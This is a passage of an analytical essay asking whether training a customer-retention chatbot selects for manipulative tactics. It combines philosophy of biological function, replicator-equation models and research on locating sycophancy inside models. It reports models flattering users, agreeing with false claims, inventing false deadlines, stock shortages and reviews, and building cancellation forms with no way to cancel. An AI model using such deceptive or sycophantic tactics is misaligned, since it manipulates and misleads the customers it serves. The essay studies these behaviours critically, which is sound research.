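A two-by-two test would. The firm would randomly assign customers to four pages, with neither change, only the timer, only the clear table, or both. Here are three patterns that it might find:

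| Page | Only the timer works | Only the clear table works | They work only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Timer only | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Clear table only | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Both changes | 7% | 7% | 7% |

All three would have given the same result in the original test, which compared only the first page with the last. If only the clear price table works, the timer is a by-product that every departing customer now sees because it was on the same page as the table. Keeping customers is then not the timer's selected-effects function, although it could still be condemned on an account based on intention, since the designer meant it to put pressure on people. If the changes work only together, perhaps because the timer alarms only people who can see what they would lose, the function belongs to the combination, and the extra point can't be divided between the parts.

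The effects of combinations are also harder to detect. With 10,000 customers on each page, the firm can compare 20,000 people who saw a timer with 20,000 who didn't, and the standard error of that difference is about a quarter of a point. To find out whether the timer's effect depends on the table, the firm has to compare two differences, which doubles the standard error and makes a one-point effect barely detectable. The firm also has to run the test soon, because if its customers have changed since the page won, the result will be about the new customers and may not explain why it won.

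### How varied replies separate features

During training nobody arranges four kinds of reply, but the chatbot's replies still vary. Some include an urgent line, some explain the prices clearly, some do both and some do neither. Suppose explaining the prices raises the chance that a customer stays by one percentage point and urgency has no effect. Replies with both features tend to make both more common, but replies with urgency alone do slightly worse than average and tend to make urgency less common. If the two features occur independently, the effects on urgency cancel out over thousands of chats, and only the clear explanation of prices becomes more common.

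In a simple model with one weight for each feature, the expected push on the urgency weight is

a × Var(urgency) + b × Cov(urgency, prices)

where a is the effect of urgency on the chance of staying and b is the effect of explaining the prices. The variance is large when the chatbot is urgent in some replies and not in others, and the covariance is positive when the two features tend to occur together. The first term corresponds to selection for urgency. The second is what urgency gains from the company it keeps. A two-by-two test with equal groups makes the covariance zero by design. In training, it is whatever the chatbot's habits make it.

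Suppose 10% of replies are urgent and 20% explain the prices, but 80% of the urgent ones also explain the prices, because the chatbot learned both habits from the same kind of sales text. The covariance is then 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06. With b at 0.01, the urgency weight gets a push of 0.0006, even though urgency keeps no customers. In the earlier one-weight example, where urgency did keep one more customer in a hundred, the push was 0.0009, so useless urgency would at first spread two-thirds as fast as effective urgency. Once nearly every reply explains the prices, the covariance falls towards zero and urgency stops spreading, but nothing in the reward reduces it again. Biologists call the same pattern in genes genetic hitchhiking. Sober describes it as the spread of a neutral or harmful gene because it lies close to a useful one on the chromosome.

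Firms assign tactics at random so that they don't mistake differences between customers for the effect of a tactic. Training also avoids this mistake, because the chatbot draws each reply at random given the conversation so far. If it writes urgent lines mostly to customers on annual plans, who tend to stay anyway, some of those customers will still get a plain reply. On average, the updates therefore reflect only the difference that urgency makes among similar customers.

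A reward model can cause training to select for a trait that played no part in people's choices. Suppose people choose replies because they explain the prices, and these replies also happen to be warmer. A reward model trained on those choices may come to give warmer replies higher scores. If it does, the chatbot becomes warmer because warmth raises its score, which means training has selected for warmth.

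### Locating a trait inside a model

If a disposition such as flattery corresponds to something identifiable inside the model, researchers can leave it out. The best-known method for this comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues from Anthropic's research programme. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method works and applies it to models partway through training.

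As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers prompt the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to show the opposite. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to show what the prompt asked for. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract the opposite's average from the trait's. The difference, called a direction, is a pattern in what the weights compute, not a list of weights. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, should produce more of the trait, and subtracting it should produce less.

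Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions corresponding to four traits, including sycophancy and "evil", at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights. Usable directions first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions could still steer the finished chatbot. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was only about 0.3 between the earliest directions and those at the end of pretraining. But each direction changed little from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers can trace the disposition's history. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training mostly strengthens or weakens existing personas. On that view, rewarding the chatbot can select a disposition without creating it, just as the firm's test selected a timer that a designer had made.

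*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested how finely such traits can be separated. It used sums and simple factual questions that the models could demonstrably answer correctly, and had the user assert an answer that was sometimes wrong, for example that 18 − 12 is 5. It looked for separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In a version of the Qwen3 model, steering towards false agreement changed the frequency of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and that of the more affected of the other two behaviours by only 1.0. The separation was weaker in a smaller Llama model, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. It was also weaker, though still visible, on harder questions about popular misconceptions.

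Agreement with a truth and agreement with a falsehood can be worded identically. In Qwen3's early layers, the directions for the two were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated, at about 0.07. A chatbot's reminder of a real deadline and its invention of a false one might likewise come from different dispositions, although nobody in this work tested that.

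Other models separate types of sycophancy differently. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on a fact from adopting the user's opinion. The internal directions for these two behaviors were close in a Gemma model, with a cosine of 0.84, and slightly opposed in a Llama model, at −0.11. In Llama, steering with one combined direction reduced the rate of opinion sycophancy to 14% at best, while steering with separate directions reduced it to 7%.

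Some attempts to find a usable direction fail. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in when a user pushes back. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering reduced sycophantic agreement far more than agreement with plain facts, even though the direction overlapped almost equally with the model's activations for both. An intervention can evidently affect one behaviour more than another even when nobody has found where the model separates them.

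Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, came closer to finding a circuit. They asked small Gemma and Llama models factual questions and then expressed doubt about the answers. A simple classifier could detect from the activations of one layer in Gemma, with 99.6% accuracy, whether the model was abandoning a correct answer, but changing those activations had erratic effects. Changing activations worked better in a small set of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. These heads drew heavily on the user's words of doubt. Intervening on them reduced the rate at which the models abandoned correct answers from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Sober's distinction therefore applies inside the model too, because signs of caving in accompany the behaviour in many places but seem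 to control it in only a few.

These experiments test what the trait does now, not why a model has it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced its origin by measuring sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, on three benchmarks. After instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. Most of the trait in these models therefore appeared before training on people's preferences, which is usually suspected of causing it.

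Yang and colleagues also projected the training data onto a sycophancy direction and found that the replies people or models had marked as better scored higher on average than the rejected ones. They treat a positive difference as a sign that preference training selects for the direction. By Sober's definitions, it shows only selection of the direction, since the better replies may have been preferred because they were clearer or more complete. OLMo 3 may show another kind of by-product. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of the answer. If those checks took no account of agreement, it increased as a by-product of selection for something else.

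The subscription firm is better placed to find out because it can combine both methods. It could steer the chatbot away from urgency in a random half of its chats and see whether fewer customers stay. This would be an A/B test of two versions of a model, with the same design as the whisky-and-ice experiment. Steering might also change the chatbot's tone, so the firm would have to check that it had removed only the urgency.

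### Does a function need a unit that can be pointed to?

The timer is a definite thing, whereas the chatbot's urgency is spread over millions of numbers that also affect its other behavior. The urgency could still have a function. Zebra stripes would keep biting flies away whether one gene produced them or hundreds did. Sober makes a related point about animals that produce equal numbers of sons and daughters: there can be selection for doing this even if different bodies achieve it in different ways. Sycophancy could similarly have the same function in Gemma and in Llama, even if one model has a single direction for it and the other has two.

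For a disposition to have a function, there must be some way to recognise it in earlier and later versions of the model, and its effects must have helped it to spread. Researchers can recognise it from transcripts, without looking inside the model. If they can also locate it inside the model, they can switch it off and measure how the reward changes, which helps show whether its effects contributed to its spread. Training a second copy of the chatbot with a different reward would also provide evidence of this.

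It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the disposition. *The natures of selection*, a critique of Sober, argues that there is no good, principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. For the chatbot, "writes whatever keeps customers" is too broad, because it covers both honest and dishonest replies and would count as selected for in any successful training run. "Warns customers called Ann on Tuesdays" is too narrow to have a history of selection.

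A reasonable rule is that training selected for a feature if changing only that feature would have changed the reward. This rule can give an awkward answer. Suppose that false deadlines keep exactly as many customers as real ones. Then training selected for mentioning a deadline, and the deadlines were false because the chatbot usually had no real one to mention. Hurrying customers would be part of the function of the chatbot's urgent lines, but deceiving them would be a by-product.

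## Does changing a single model count as selection?

Any claim about what training selected for assumes that training is a form of selection, and there is a serious case that it isn't. Selection normally works on a varied collection. Some members last or multiply and others disappear, so the collection changes even if no member does. The subscription firm has only one chatbot. Training adjusts its weights, much as a teacher corrects a pupil, without making it compete with rivals or breeding new chatbots from it. At the end, the firm has the same chatbot with different behavior.

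Levins and Lewontin (2026) distinguish transformational theories from variational ones in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, an essay from the 1980s. In a transformational theory, the whole changes because the individual things in it change. A photograph in a developing bath changes this way, as each patch of the paper darkens. In a variational theory, the individuals already differ, and the whole changes because some kinds become more common. The evolution of living things was the only variational historical process Levins and Lewontin knew of.

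Sober illustrates the same contrast in *The Nature of Selection* with a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. If the school admitted only children who could already read at that level, its admissions policy explains why the room contains only third-grade readers. The policy doesn't explain why any particular child can read, since each child could read just as well before being admitted. Explaining that requires an account of how the child learned. Only this second kind of explanation seems to apply to the chatbot, which learned to be pushy and wasn't picked from a group for being pushy. If learning isn't selection, the chatbot's urgency has no direct selected-effects function, no matter how many customers it keeps.

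Sober concluded that natural selection can never explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than different ones. *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2022) argues that a prominent criticism by the philosopher Bence Nanay does not address what Sober actually claimed. Garson, who otherwise thinks selection can do a lot, suspects that Sober is right. Selection explains how common stripes are among zebras, but an individual zebra has stripes because of what it inherited and how it developed.

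This counts against treating the chatbot as a selected individual. But "urgent in 10% of chats" describes a frequency as well as a trait of one chatbot. Similarly, the average reading level in Sober's classroom is a trait of a single class, and the admissions policy explains it. So training might still select among the chatbot's behaviors. If so, it would explain why urgent replies have become common, but not why a particular customer got one on a particular evening.

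### A live page is a single lineage too

Someone who looks at the firm's cancellation page every Monday also sees one thing changing. In March the page is plain, in April it has a timer, and in June the timer is red. Each version is based on the one before, and nearly all the time only one is live. The current page and a new version run side by side only during each test, which lasts a couple of weeks.

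On most accounts, two pages are enough for selection, even if they coexist only briefly. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) lists three conditions under which any entities in nature may evolve: variation, reproduction and heritability. A/B testing meets all three with only two pages, although automated systems can test more. The pages differ, the firm copies the winner for every customer, and the next challenger inherits most of the winner's features.

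The chatbot also has variation, since it writes both urgent and plain replies, but it doesn't copy them in any obvious sense. Rewarding an urgent reply makes similar replies more likely, but the rewarded reply doesn't produce them. A developer who trains several chatbots and releases one is choosing among whole models, but a single training run involves no such choice. Whether a single run counts as selection therefore largely depends on whether selection requires copying.

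### Retention without copying

Many philosophers who explain functions by selection have required copying. Garson considers this requirement arbitrary. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of their size, shape or connections, and he thinks an activity that makes a neuron outlast others can become its function. Similarly, he thinks that if an infant learns by trial and error that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, bringing the father can become the cry's function. On his generalised theory, a trait has a function if one of its activities caused it to spread more, or last longer, than alternatives in a population.

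His main argument is that there is no reason to insist on copying if differential retention can do what the traditional theory does. Philosophers accept that theory because it explains why a trait exists and how it can malfunction, and because it agrees fairly well with what biologists say has a function.

The crying infant is quite similar to the chatbot, since each is a single learner that tries various behaviours and repeats those that are rewarded. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) describes operant conditioning, in which rewards make a behaviour more frequent, as formally analogous to natural selection, an analogy the psychologist B. F. Skinner had already drawn. Even Millikan, who thinks functions require something like copying, allows that learned behaviours can have functions, because a learner repeats the ones that bring a reward.

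However, a trait can persist because of its effects without having been selected. In a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out every scientist who comes to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but that isn't its function, since nothing selected this leak over an alternative. Similarly, a chatbot could have a habit of giving a reply so intimidating that customers never complain about it, and the firm therefore never finds out and never removes it. This habit might meet the explanation condition without having been selected.

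### Rocks on a beach

Critics of Garson's theory usually object that it gives functions to too many things. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard. Yet no biologist would say that the hardness is there to resist erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it crumbles.

Garson first answered that selection happens in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. Rocks scattered on a beach don't affect each other this way. Neander then suggested heaping the rocks up, so that the waves rub them together and the hard ones grind down the soft. Garson replied that members of a population interact with many others, not only their neighbours. Peter Schulte and Brandon Conley offered counterexamples. Schulte's was a rockfall in which the stones keep smashing into each other, and Conley's was a rock tumbler.

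Conley would bring back the copying requirement and use derived functions for cases without copying. A particular synapse has no history of copying, but the brain's mechanism for pruning synapses does, and a synapse can get its function from that mechanism. A similar argument could apply to the chatbot. Companies have copied reinforcement learning from one another because it produces models that score well, so the method arguably has a direct function, and an urgent line that it produces could have a derived one. Nothing inside the chatbot would need to be a population. Garson replies that the copying requirement doesn't exclude the odd cases either. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and one can imagine a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, but he doesn't think the crystals or the smoothness have functions.

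Pierrick Bourrat objects that Garson picked the definition of a population that suited him. Ecologists speak of the wolf population of Idaho without asking whether all the wolves affect each other. Lewontin counted it as natural selection when two strains of bacteria multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Garson concedes that he hadn't justified his choice. He now defends it by arguing that functions shouldn't depend on an observer's interests. An ecologist chooses which wolves to group together, but that choice doesn't determine whether two of them affect each other's survival.

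Garson changed the definition because of Schulte's criticism. Schulte thinks that the members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. A fast mouse does this when it reaches the food first and leaves a slow mouse hungry, but a hard rock that grinds a soft one gains nothing and even wears itself down a little. Garson accepts the idea but finds the wording too broad, since it would cover an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it and so makes others ill. In Garson's view, competitors need something to compete over. He also sees no reason to exclude cooperation, as when one animal helps another reach the water.

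In his 2024 definition, a trait's function is still an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population. A population is now a collection of individuals of one type that use a common resource. Each individual's use affects how well the others can use the resource, and therefore their prospects of lasting, surviving or reproducing.

The firm's two pages pass this test. The shared resource is the position of default page, which only one can hold. When the timer page becomes the default, the plain page loses every future customer. Before that, during the A/B test, each page has its own customers, and what happens on one doesn't affect the other.

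### Tactics that grow like populations

For the chatbot, it helps to write down how the shares of different tactics change during training. Suppose it chooses from a fixed list and uses tactic i with probability p_i. Each tactic has its own adjustable score s_i, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

If r_i is the share of customers who stay after tactic i, then the expected reward is the average, r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j. A small increase in one score changes this average at the rate

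∂r̄/∂s_i = p_i(r_i − r̄)

Raising the score of a tactic therefore helps if the tactic does better than average, and it helps more if the chatbot already uses the tactic a lot. The ordinary gradient moves each score at this rate. The natural gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move rather than how far the scores do. In this model, switching to it amounts to dividing by p_i:

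ds_i/dt = r_i − r̄

Here t is the amount of training, meaning the number of small steps multiplied by their size. By the softmax formula, the probabilities follow the scores according to

dp_i/dt = p_i(ds_i/dt − Σ_j p_j ds_j/dt)

The sum on the right is the average deviation from the average, which is zero. What remains is

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

Biologists know this as the replicator equation, where p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i and r_i is how fast that type multiplies. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the same match for a standard discrete form of the equation, in which each step multiplies every option's probability by e raised to the power of that option's expected reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Both results assume that every option has its own score. This isn't true of a language model, because the same weights help set the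 probability of every reply.

Suppose the firm's chatbot starts with three tactics. It gives plain information in 90% of chats, appeals to guilt in 8% and creates false urgency in 2%. Plain information keeps 6% of customers, guilt 9% and false urgency 12%. (These figures differ from the earlier example, where urgency kept only 7%.) The replicator equation gives the following shares:

| Training so far (t) | Plain information | Guilt | False urgency | Customers who stay |
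|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 6.4% |
| 40 | 65% | 19% | 16% | 7.5% |
| 63 | 39% | 23% | 38% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 9% | 15% | 76% | 11.0% |
| 150 | 1% | 4% | 95% | 11.8% |

In the solution, each share is proportional to its starting value times e^(r_i t). Urgency's share equals that of plain information when 0.02e^(0.12t) = 0.9e^(0.06t), so t = ln(45)/0.06, or about 63. Guilt's share peaks at the same moment and then declines, although guilt still keeps 9% of the customers who receive it. A tactic's share grows only while its rate is above the average, and by then the average has also reached 9%.

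With the ordinary gradient, the shares follow a different equation:

dp_i/dt = p_i[p_i(r_i − r̄) − Σ_j p_j²(r_j − r̄)]

The extra p_i inside the bracket makes a rare tactic grow slowly at first. At the start, the score for urgency rises at 0.02 × 0.0564, or about 0.0011, and the score for guilt at 0.08 × 0.0264, or about 0.0021. So guilt initially becomes more common relative to urgency, even though urgency keeps more customers. In a numerical solution of the equations, guilt overtakes plain information at a t of roughly 250. Urgency matches plain information only at about 450, when guilt accounts for nearly three-quarters of replies, and doesn't overtake guilt until about 650. With a larger step size, the firm would go through the same stages in the same order, but in fewer steps. If the firm stopped training at 400, its chatbot would mostly use guilt, and the firm might well conclude that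 guilt works best.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove two general results about the ordinary gradient in a model of this kind. Given unlimited training, the share of every option that earns less than the best one shrinks toward zero. If several options tie for best, the one that starts out most common increases its lead over the others. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, two equally good tactics stay in the same ratio forever.

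The second result complicates claims about function. If guilt and urgency kept the same number of customers, guilt could still become far more common because the chatbot's pretraining text contained more of it. Guilt's effect on customers would then explain why it became more common than plain information, but not why it became more common than urgency.

### What would the tactics compete for?

The decline in guilt's share in the table might be only arithmetic, not the result of competition with a stronger tactic. Shares can follow the replicator equation whether or not anything competes. For example, three strains of bacteria could multiply in a large flask at rates of 6%, 9% and 12%, starting from the same shares as the chatbot's tactics. With enough food for all of them, none would affect the others. Their shares would still follow the equation exactly, and the middle strain's share would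 peak and then fall while its numbers kept growing.

The fact that the probabilities add up to one doesn't establish competition either. The shares of hard and soft rocks on the beach also add up to one, and the share of hard rocks rises as the soft ones crumble. If this were enough for competition, Garson's criterion would no longer exclude the rocks.

Chats with customers are a better candidate for the shared resource. A limited number of customers come to cancel, and in the simple model each gets one tactic, so a chat that uses guilt can't also use urgency. The bacteria have numbers as well as shares, so a strain can grow while its share falls. The chatbot's tactics have no equivalent of those numbers. Their scores aren't an equivalent, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the chatbot's behaviour. A tactic persists only in the sense that the chatbot uses it in some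 share of its chats, and one tactic can gain chats only if others lose them.

With the ordinary gradient, each tactic also affects how quickly the others grow relative to one another. In the worked example, guilt initially gains on plain information about a fifth faster than it would without urgency, because urgency raises the average and so leaves plain information further below it. Under the replicator equation, removing urgency would not affect the ratio of guilt to plain information.

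So the tactics plausibly meet the 2024 definition. Some doubt remains about whether they are "individuals", since a tactic is a way of behaving rather than an object like a mouse or a neuron. But Garson explicitly includes psychological dispositions, and an infant's cries are no more object-like than a chatbot's replies. Anyone who counts the cries as individuals therefore has little reason to exclude the chatbot's urgent line. Someone who excludes both could still use Conley's account of derived functions.

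### Sorting and changing in a real model

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model in which reinforcement learning comes close to pure sorting. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question had a label, A or B. Half the answers came from a character called Alice, who correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and the other half came from Bob, who does the reverse. Afterward, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

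Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had stopped answering as Bob but hadn't lost the ability to answer the questions. It hadn't learned much either, since the original Gemma scored 65.1% on the same questions. If training only raised Alice's share of the answers from half to all, accuracy on A should have about doubled. It rose by less, apparently because the tests always took the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates small imbalances. In a preliminary rerun that drew answers at random from the model's probabilities, accuracy on A rose from 30% to 60%.

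This shows that training a single model can be variational, with Alice and Bob as the varied individuals, but not that it usually is. Barzdukas and colleagues included the two characters on purpose and don't expect their examples to closely resemble naturally arising failures. In an ordinary chatbot, the tactics themselves change along with their shares.

The two kinds of change can sometimes be separated. Suppose the firm rates the pressure in each reply from 0 to 10. At first, 10% of replies are urgent and score 5, and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.5. After training, 20% are urgent and score 7, for an average of 1.4. If the urgent replies had only become more common, the average would have risen to 1.0, so sorting accounts for 0.5 of the increase. The other 0.4 comes from the urgent replies becoming harsher. The Price equation, a basic identity in evolutionary theory, splits the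 change in any population's average in this way.

This split depends on how finely one divides the replies, though. The harsher wording may have spread because harsh urgent replies kept more customers than mild urgent ones, which would again be sorting, but within the urgent group. Dividing the replies ever more finely threatens to make the idea of selection empty. A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so one could describe any change to the model as a change in the shares of replies it could already produce. Critics made a similar complaint about "neural Darwinism", the theory that the brain develops by selection among its connections. Garson reports their objection that all synapse formation looks like selection at some level of abstraction. He thinks they misunderstood what the theory commits one to, and he contrasts selection with neural construction, another way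 brain activity can form synapses.

For the chatbot, one can draw the line at the sentences it actually tried. If a threatening sentence had one chance in a trillion of appearing and never did, its own effect on customers can't have made it more likely. It became more likely because it resembles sentences the chatbot did use, and any function it has must come from them.

### Is natural selection a form of gradient ascent?

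Some researchers go further and claim that evolution and gradient methods are mathematically equivalent. If that were true without qualification, training would seem to count as selection.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that biologists have long described evolution as climbing a slope. In an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s, the average of a trait moves in proportion to the genetic variation in the population and the slope of the logarithm of fitness. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* derives the connection for a simple case. The organisms reproduce asexually, a list of continuous numbers represents the genes of each, and all of them lie close to the population's average. They leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, with small random mutations. From one generation to the next,

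new average = old average + σ² × slope of log fitness

where σ² is the variance of the population. Variation does the job that the step size does in training. Mutations keep adding to the variance, which would eventually break the assumption that everyone is close to the average, so Grimmer's method follows a randomly chosen part of the population instead. That choice adds random noise, which corresponds to genetic drift, and the result is a noisy form of gradient ascent.

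The firm could reproduce its first gradient step by selection. In the earlier example with a single weight, the chatbot kept 6.1% of customers and the slope of its expected reward was 0.0009. Suppose the firm ran thousands of these chatbots with slightly different weights, with a variance of 0.061, and replaced them with copies in proportion to the customers each had kept. The average weight would rise by about the variance times the slope of log fitness, or 0.061 × 0.0009/0.061 = 0.0009. Training a single chatbot with a step size of 1 raised its weight by the same amount.

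Someone who saw only the average urgency couldn't tell whether less urgent chatbots had left fewer copies or a single chatbot had been changed. Selected-effects functions depend on which of these happened, so a formula that describes both histories can't be used to tell whether there was selection among models.

Grimmer's claims are also more limited than the word "equivalent" suggests. *Direct From Darwin* concludes that several standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent, faithfully simulate evolution once one adds a particular kind of noise. The amount of noise has to equal the variance that mutation adds in a generation minus any change in the variance of the group being followed. Developers have no reason to add this noise when they train a chatbot. Adam, a leading optimisation method, also needs a change to its momentum term, the part that carries earlier updates forward.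 *Evolutionary Meta-Learning* applies the equivalence to changes between training runs, as researchers revise a model's starting weights and its learning method. Grimmer compares the updates within a run to the development of one organism, the same comparison made in the original objection to calling them selection.

According to Grimmer, earlier results also have limits. Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent with noise, but their rule for accepting mutations came from physics rather than population genetics. Kucharavy and colleagues used a proper model from genetics in 2023, but their result covers only basic stochastic gradient descent. In 2025 Frank fitted evolution, Newton's method and Bayesian updating into one general formula. In Grimmer's view, the formula classifies methods but doesn't identify the evolutionary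 process that would carry out a given one.

Training and mutation also differ in their noise. In training, the noise comes from which customers happen to be in a batch. If two weights both promote urgency, an unlucky batch pushes both down, whereas simple models of mutation change each weight independently. Proofs of equivalence often also assume that mutations are vanishingly small and that fitness never changes. Under those assumptions, it is hardly surprising that the two processes move in the same direction. Any method that tries tiny changes in all directions and favours improvements will on average move up the slope, because nothing else in the problem singles out a direction.

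The stages of training differ in what they try out. In pretraining, the model doesn't show its replies to anyone. It learns a sales pitch because the pitch was in the training text, regardless of how it would affect a reader. In preference training, people compare replies. If these come from an earlier version of the same model, the process looks like selection among the model's own tactics, but they may also come from other models or human writers. In the firm's reinforcement learning, the chatbot tries its own tactics on customers. By Garson's standard, the same urgent line could have no selected-effects function at the end of pretraining and acquire one during the firm's training.

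## Where do candidate tactics come from, and how many are tried?

An A/B test or a training run can favour a tactic only once it exists. At the subscription firm, a designer thought of the countdown timer, while the chatbot's first urgent lines came from patterns it learned in pretraining. A firm that tests pages may try a few dozen ideas a year, whereas a chatbot in training writes a new reply in every chat. Training therefore seems to try a far wider range of tactics, though much of the variety in the replies is only in the wording.

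### Counting the possibilities

Suppose the cancellation page has eight elements, such as the headline, the main button and the space for the timer, and designers write four options for each. That makes 4^8 = 65,536 possible pages. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could in principle write 100,000^100 = 10^500 different replies of 100 tokens.

The first figure is the number of combinations of finished options, each of which a person thought worth writing, while the second is the number of possible strings of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A designer who types a 100-token paragraph for the page also picks one of those 10^500 strings, but doesn't search them all.

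At each point in a reply, the chatbot gives most of the probability to a few tokens that would continue the text sensibly, so it doesn't pick evenly from all the strings. If it always had three equally likely tokens to choose from, it could write 3^100 different 100-token replies, or about 5 × 10^47. That is still more than customers could ever read, but most of these replies would be rewordings of one another. The chatbot may use few enough tactics that an employee could list most of them after reading a few thousand transcripts.

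Training starts from this repertoire, since a tactic that the chatbot never uses can't earn reward. But the repertoire can shift. Once half of the chatbot's replies are urgent, it will write kinds of urgent line that were too unlikely to appear at the start, and some of those may earn reward. Designers similarly build on what they already have. For example, they propose making a timer red only after someone has added a timer.

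### Tactics that models offer unprompted

A firm's chance of ending up with a manipulative chatbot therefore depends partly on which tactics the model already uses. Two studies of web design provide some evidence about this.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues asked 20 people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT twice for a version that would sell more of the shop's own shoe or get more sign-ups. The requests had to be neutral, so the researchers excluded anyone who mentioned a particular design element, told ChatGPT what to do with one, or used a word such as "force".

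Of the 20 first versions, 14 contained no deceptive design. After the two requests, every page had at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The final pages included 11 limited-time messages, 7 claims of low stock and 2 countdown timers. ChatGPT had no information about the shop's stock or customers, so it made up the shortages and the glowing reviews. It gave no warning about any of this, and only four participants expressed concern when the researchers asked about the results.

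These people had asked for more sales, but *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) included a condition with no stated goal. Four models wrote 1,080 parts of online shops, such as search panels, shopping carts and cancellation forms, and four annotators with a background in interaction design checked them. When the prompt mentioned nobody's interests, 52.5% of the parts contained a deceptive design. The share was 68.3% when the prompt listed business goals such as maximising revenue, and 46.7% when it listed principles of usability.

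The membership cancellation forms are the most similar to the subscription firm's page. Across all three conditions, 81.9% of these forms contained a deceptive design. Some listed what the customer would lose, and one warned that customers who came back might not get a promotional price. The most extreme had a button to pause the membership but no way to cancel it.

The overall percentages are probably too high as a measure of manipulation. Chen and colleagues counted the use of colour to encourage a click (226 instances) and sign-up forms without a privacy policy. Their prompt also told the models to make each part closely resemble a real shop, which encouraged them to copy whatever real shops do. But a cancellation form that doesn't let anyone cancel is clearly deceptive.

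Changing the models' instructions had a limited effect. In a follow-up with two of the models and six kinds of component, 54.2% of the components had a deceptive design under the original prompt, 48.6% when the prompt told the models to avoid such designs, and 38.9% with a list of twelve rules about human values. The differences were not statistically significant.

Neither study shows which stage of training the tactics came from, because all the models had been through more than pretraining. Lin argues in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* that models inherit the tactics from a web full of deceptive design, but the paper proposes an audit and reports no results. The models also don't simply reproduce the web's proportions. Social pressure, including false urgency and claims of popularity, made up 91% of the deceptive designs in an earlier survey of 11,000 shopping sites, but 14% of those in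 the models' components. Some of the gap may come from differences in counting, since the earlier survey used different categories and looked at whole sites.

Which stage is responsible matters less to the firm, because a model it buys today may already have guilt, loss and urgency in its repertoire before the firm trains it to retain customers. Human designers draw on much the same source. Krauß and colleagues cite the designer Harry Brignull's observation that deceptive patterns spread when designers copy what seems to work on successful sites. Designers can also ask a language model for variants, and the A/B test then selects from the model's repertoire.

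### How many tests do companies run?

Spotify's *What is a Win Rate?* reports that the music service runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. About 12% of them, or some 1,200 a year, produce a statistically significant improvement in their main measure. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* gives the 12% figure for the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each run more than 20,000 experiments a year. Bain's *Can Marketing Experimentation Become Your Superpower?* reports that the travel site Booking.com has over 1,000 running at any moment.

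Success rates vary with how much a company has already improved its product. Spotify reports that about a third of well-designed experiments at Microsoft have a significant positive result, a third are flat and a third are negative, while the usual success rate for mature products is 10–20%. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* adds that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after detecting harm to another measure.

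These totals overstate how many rounds of testing any one page gets, because most of the tests run at the same time on different parts of a product. Spotify's mobile home screen is a better guide. More than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on it in a year. Even with hundreds of millions of users, Spotify says it constantly struggles to test more ideas with greater precision.

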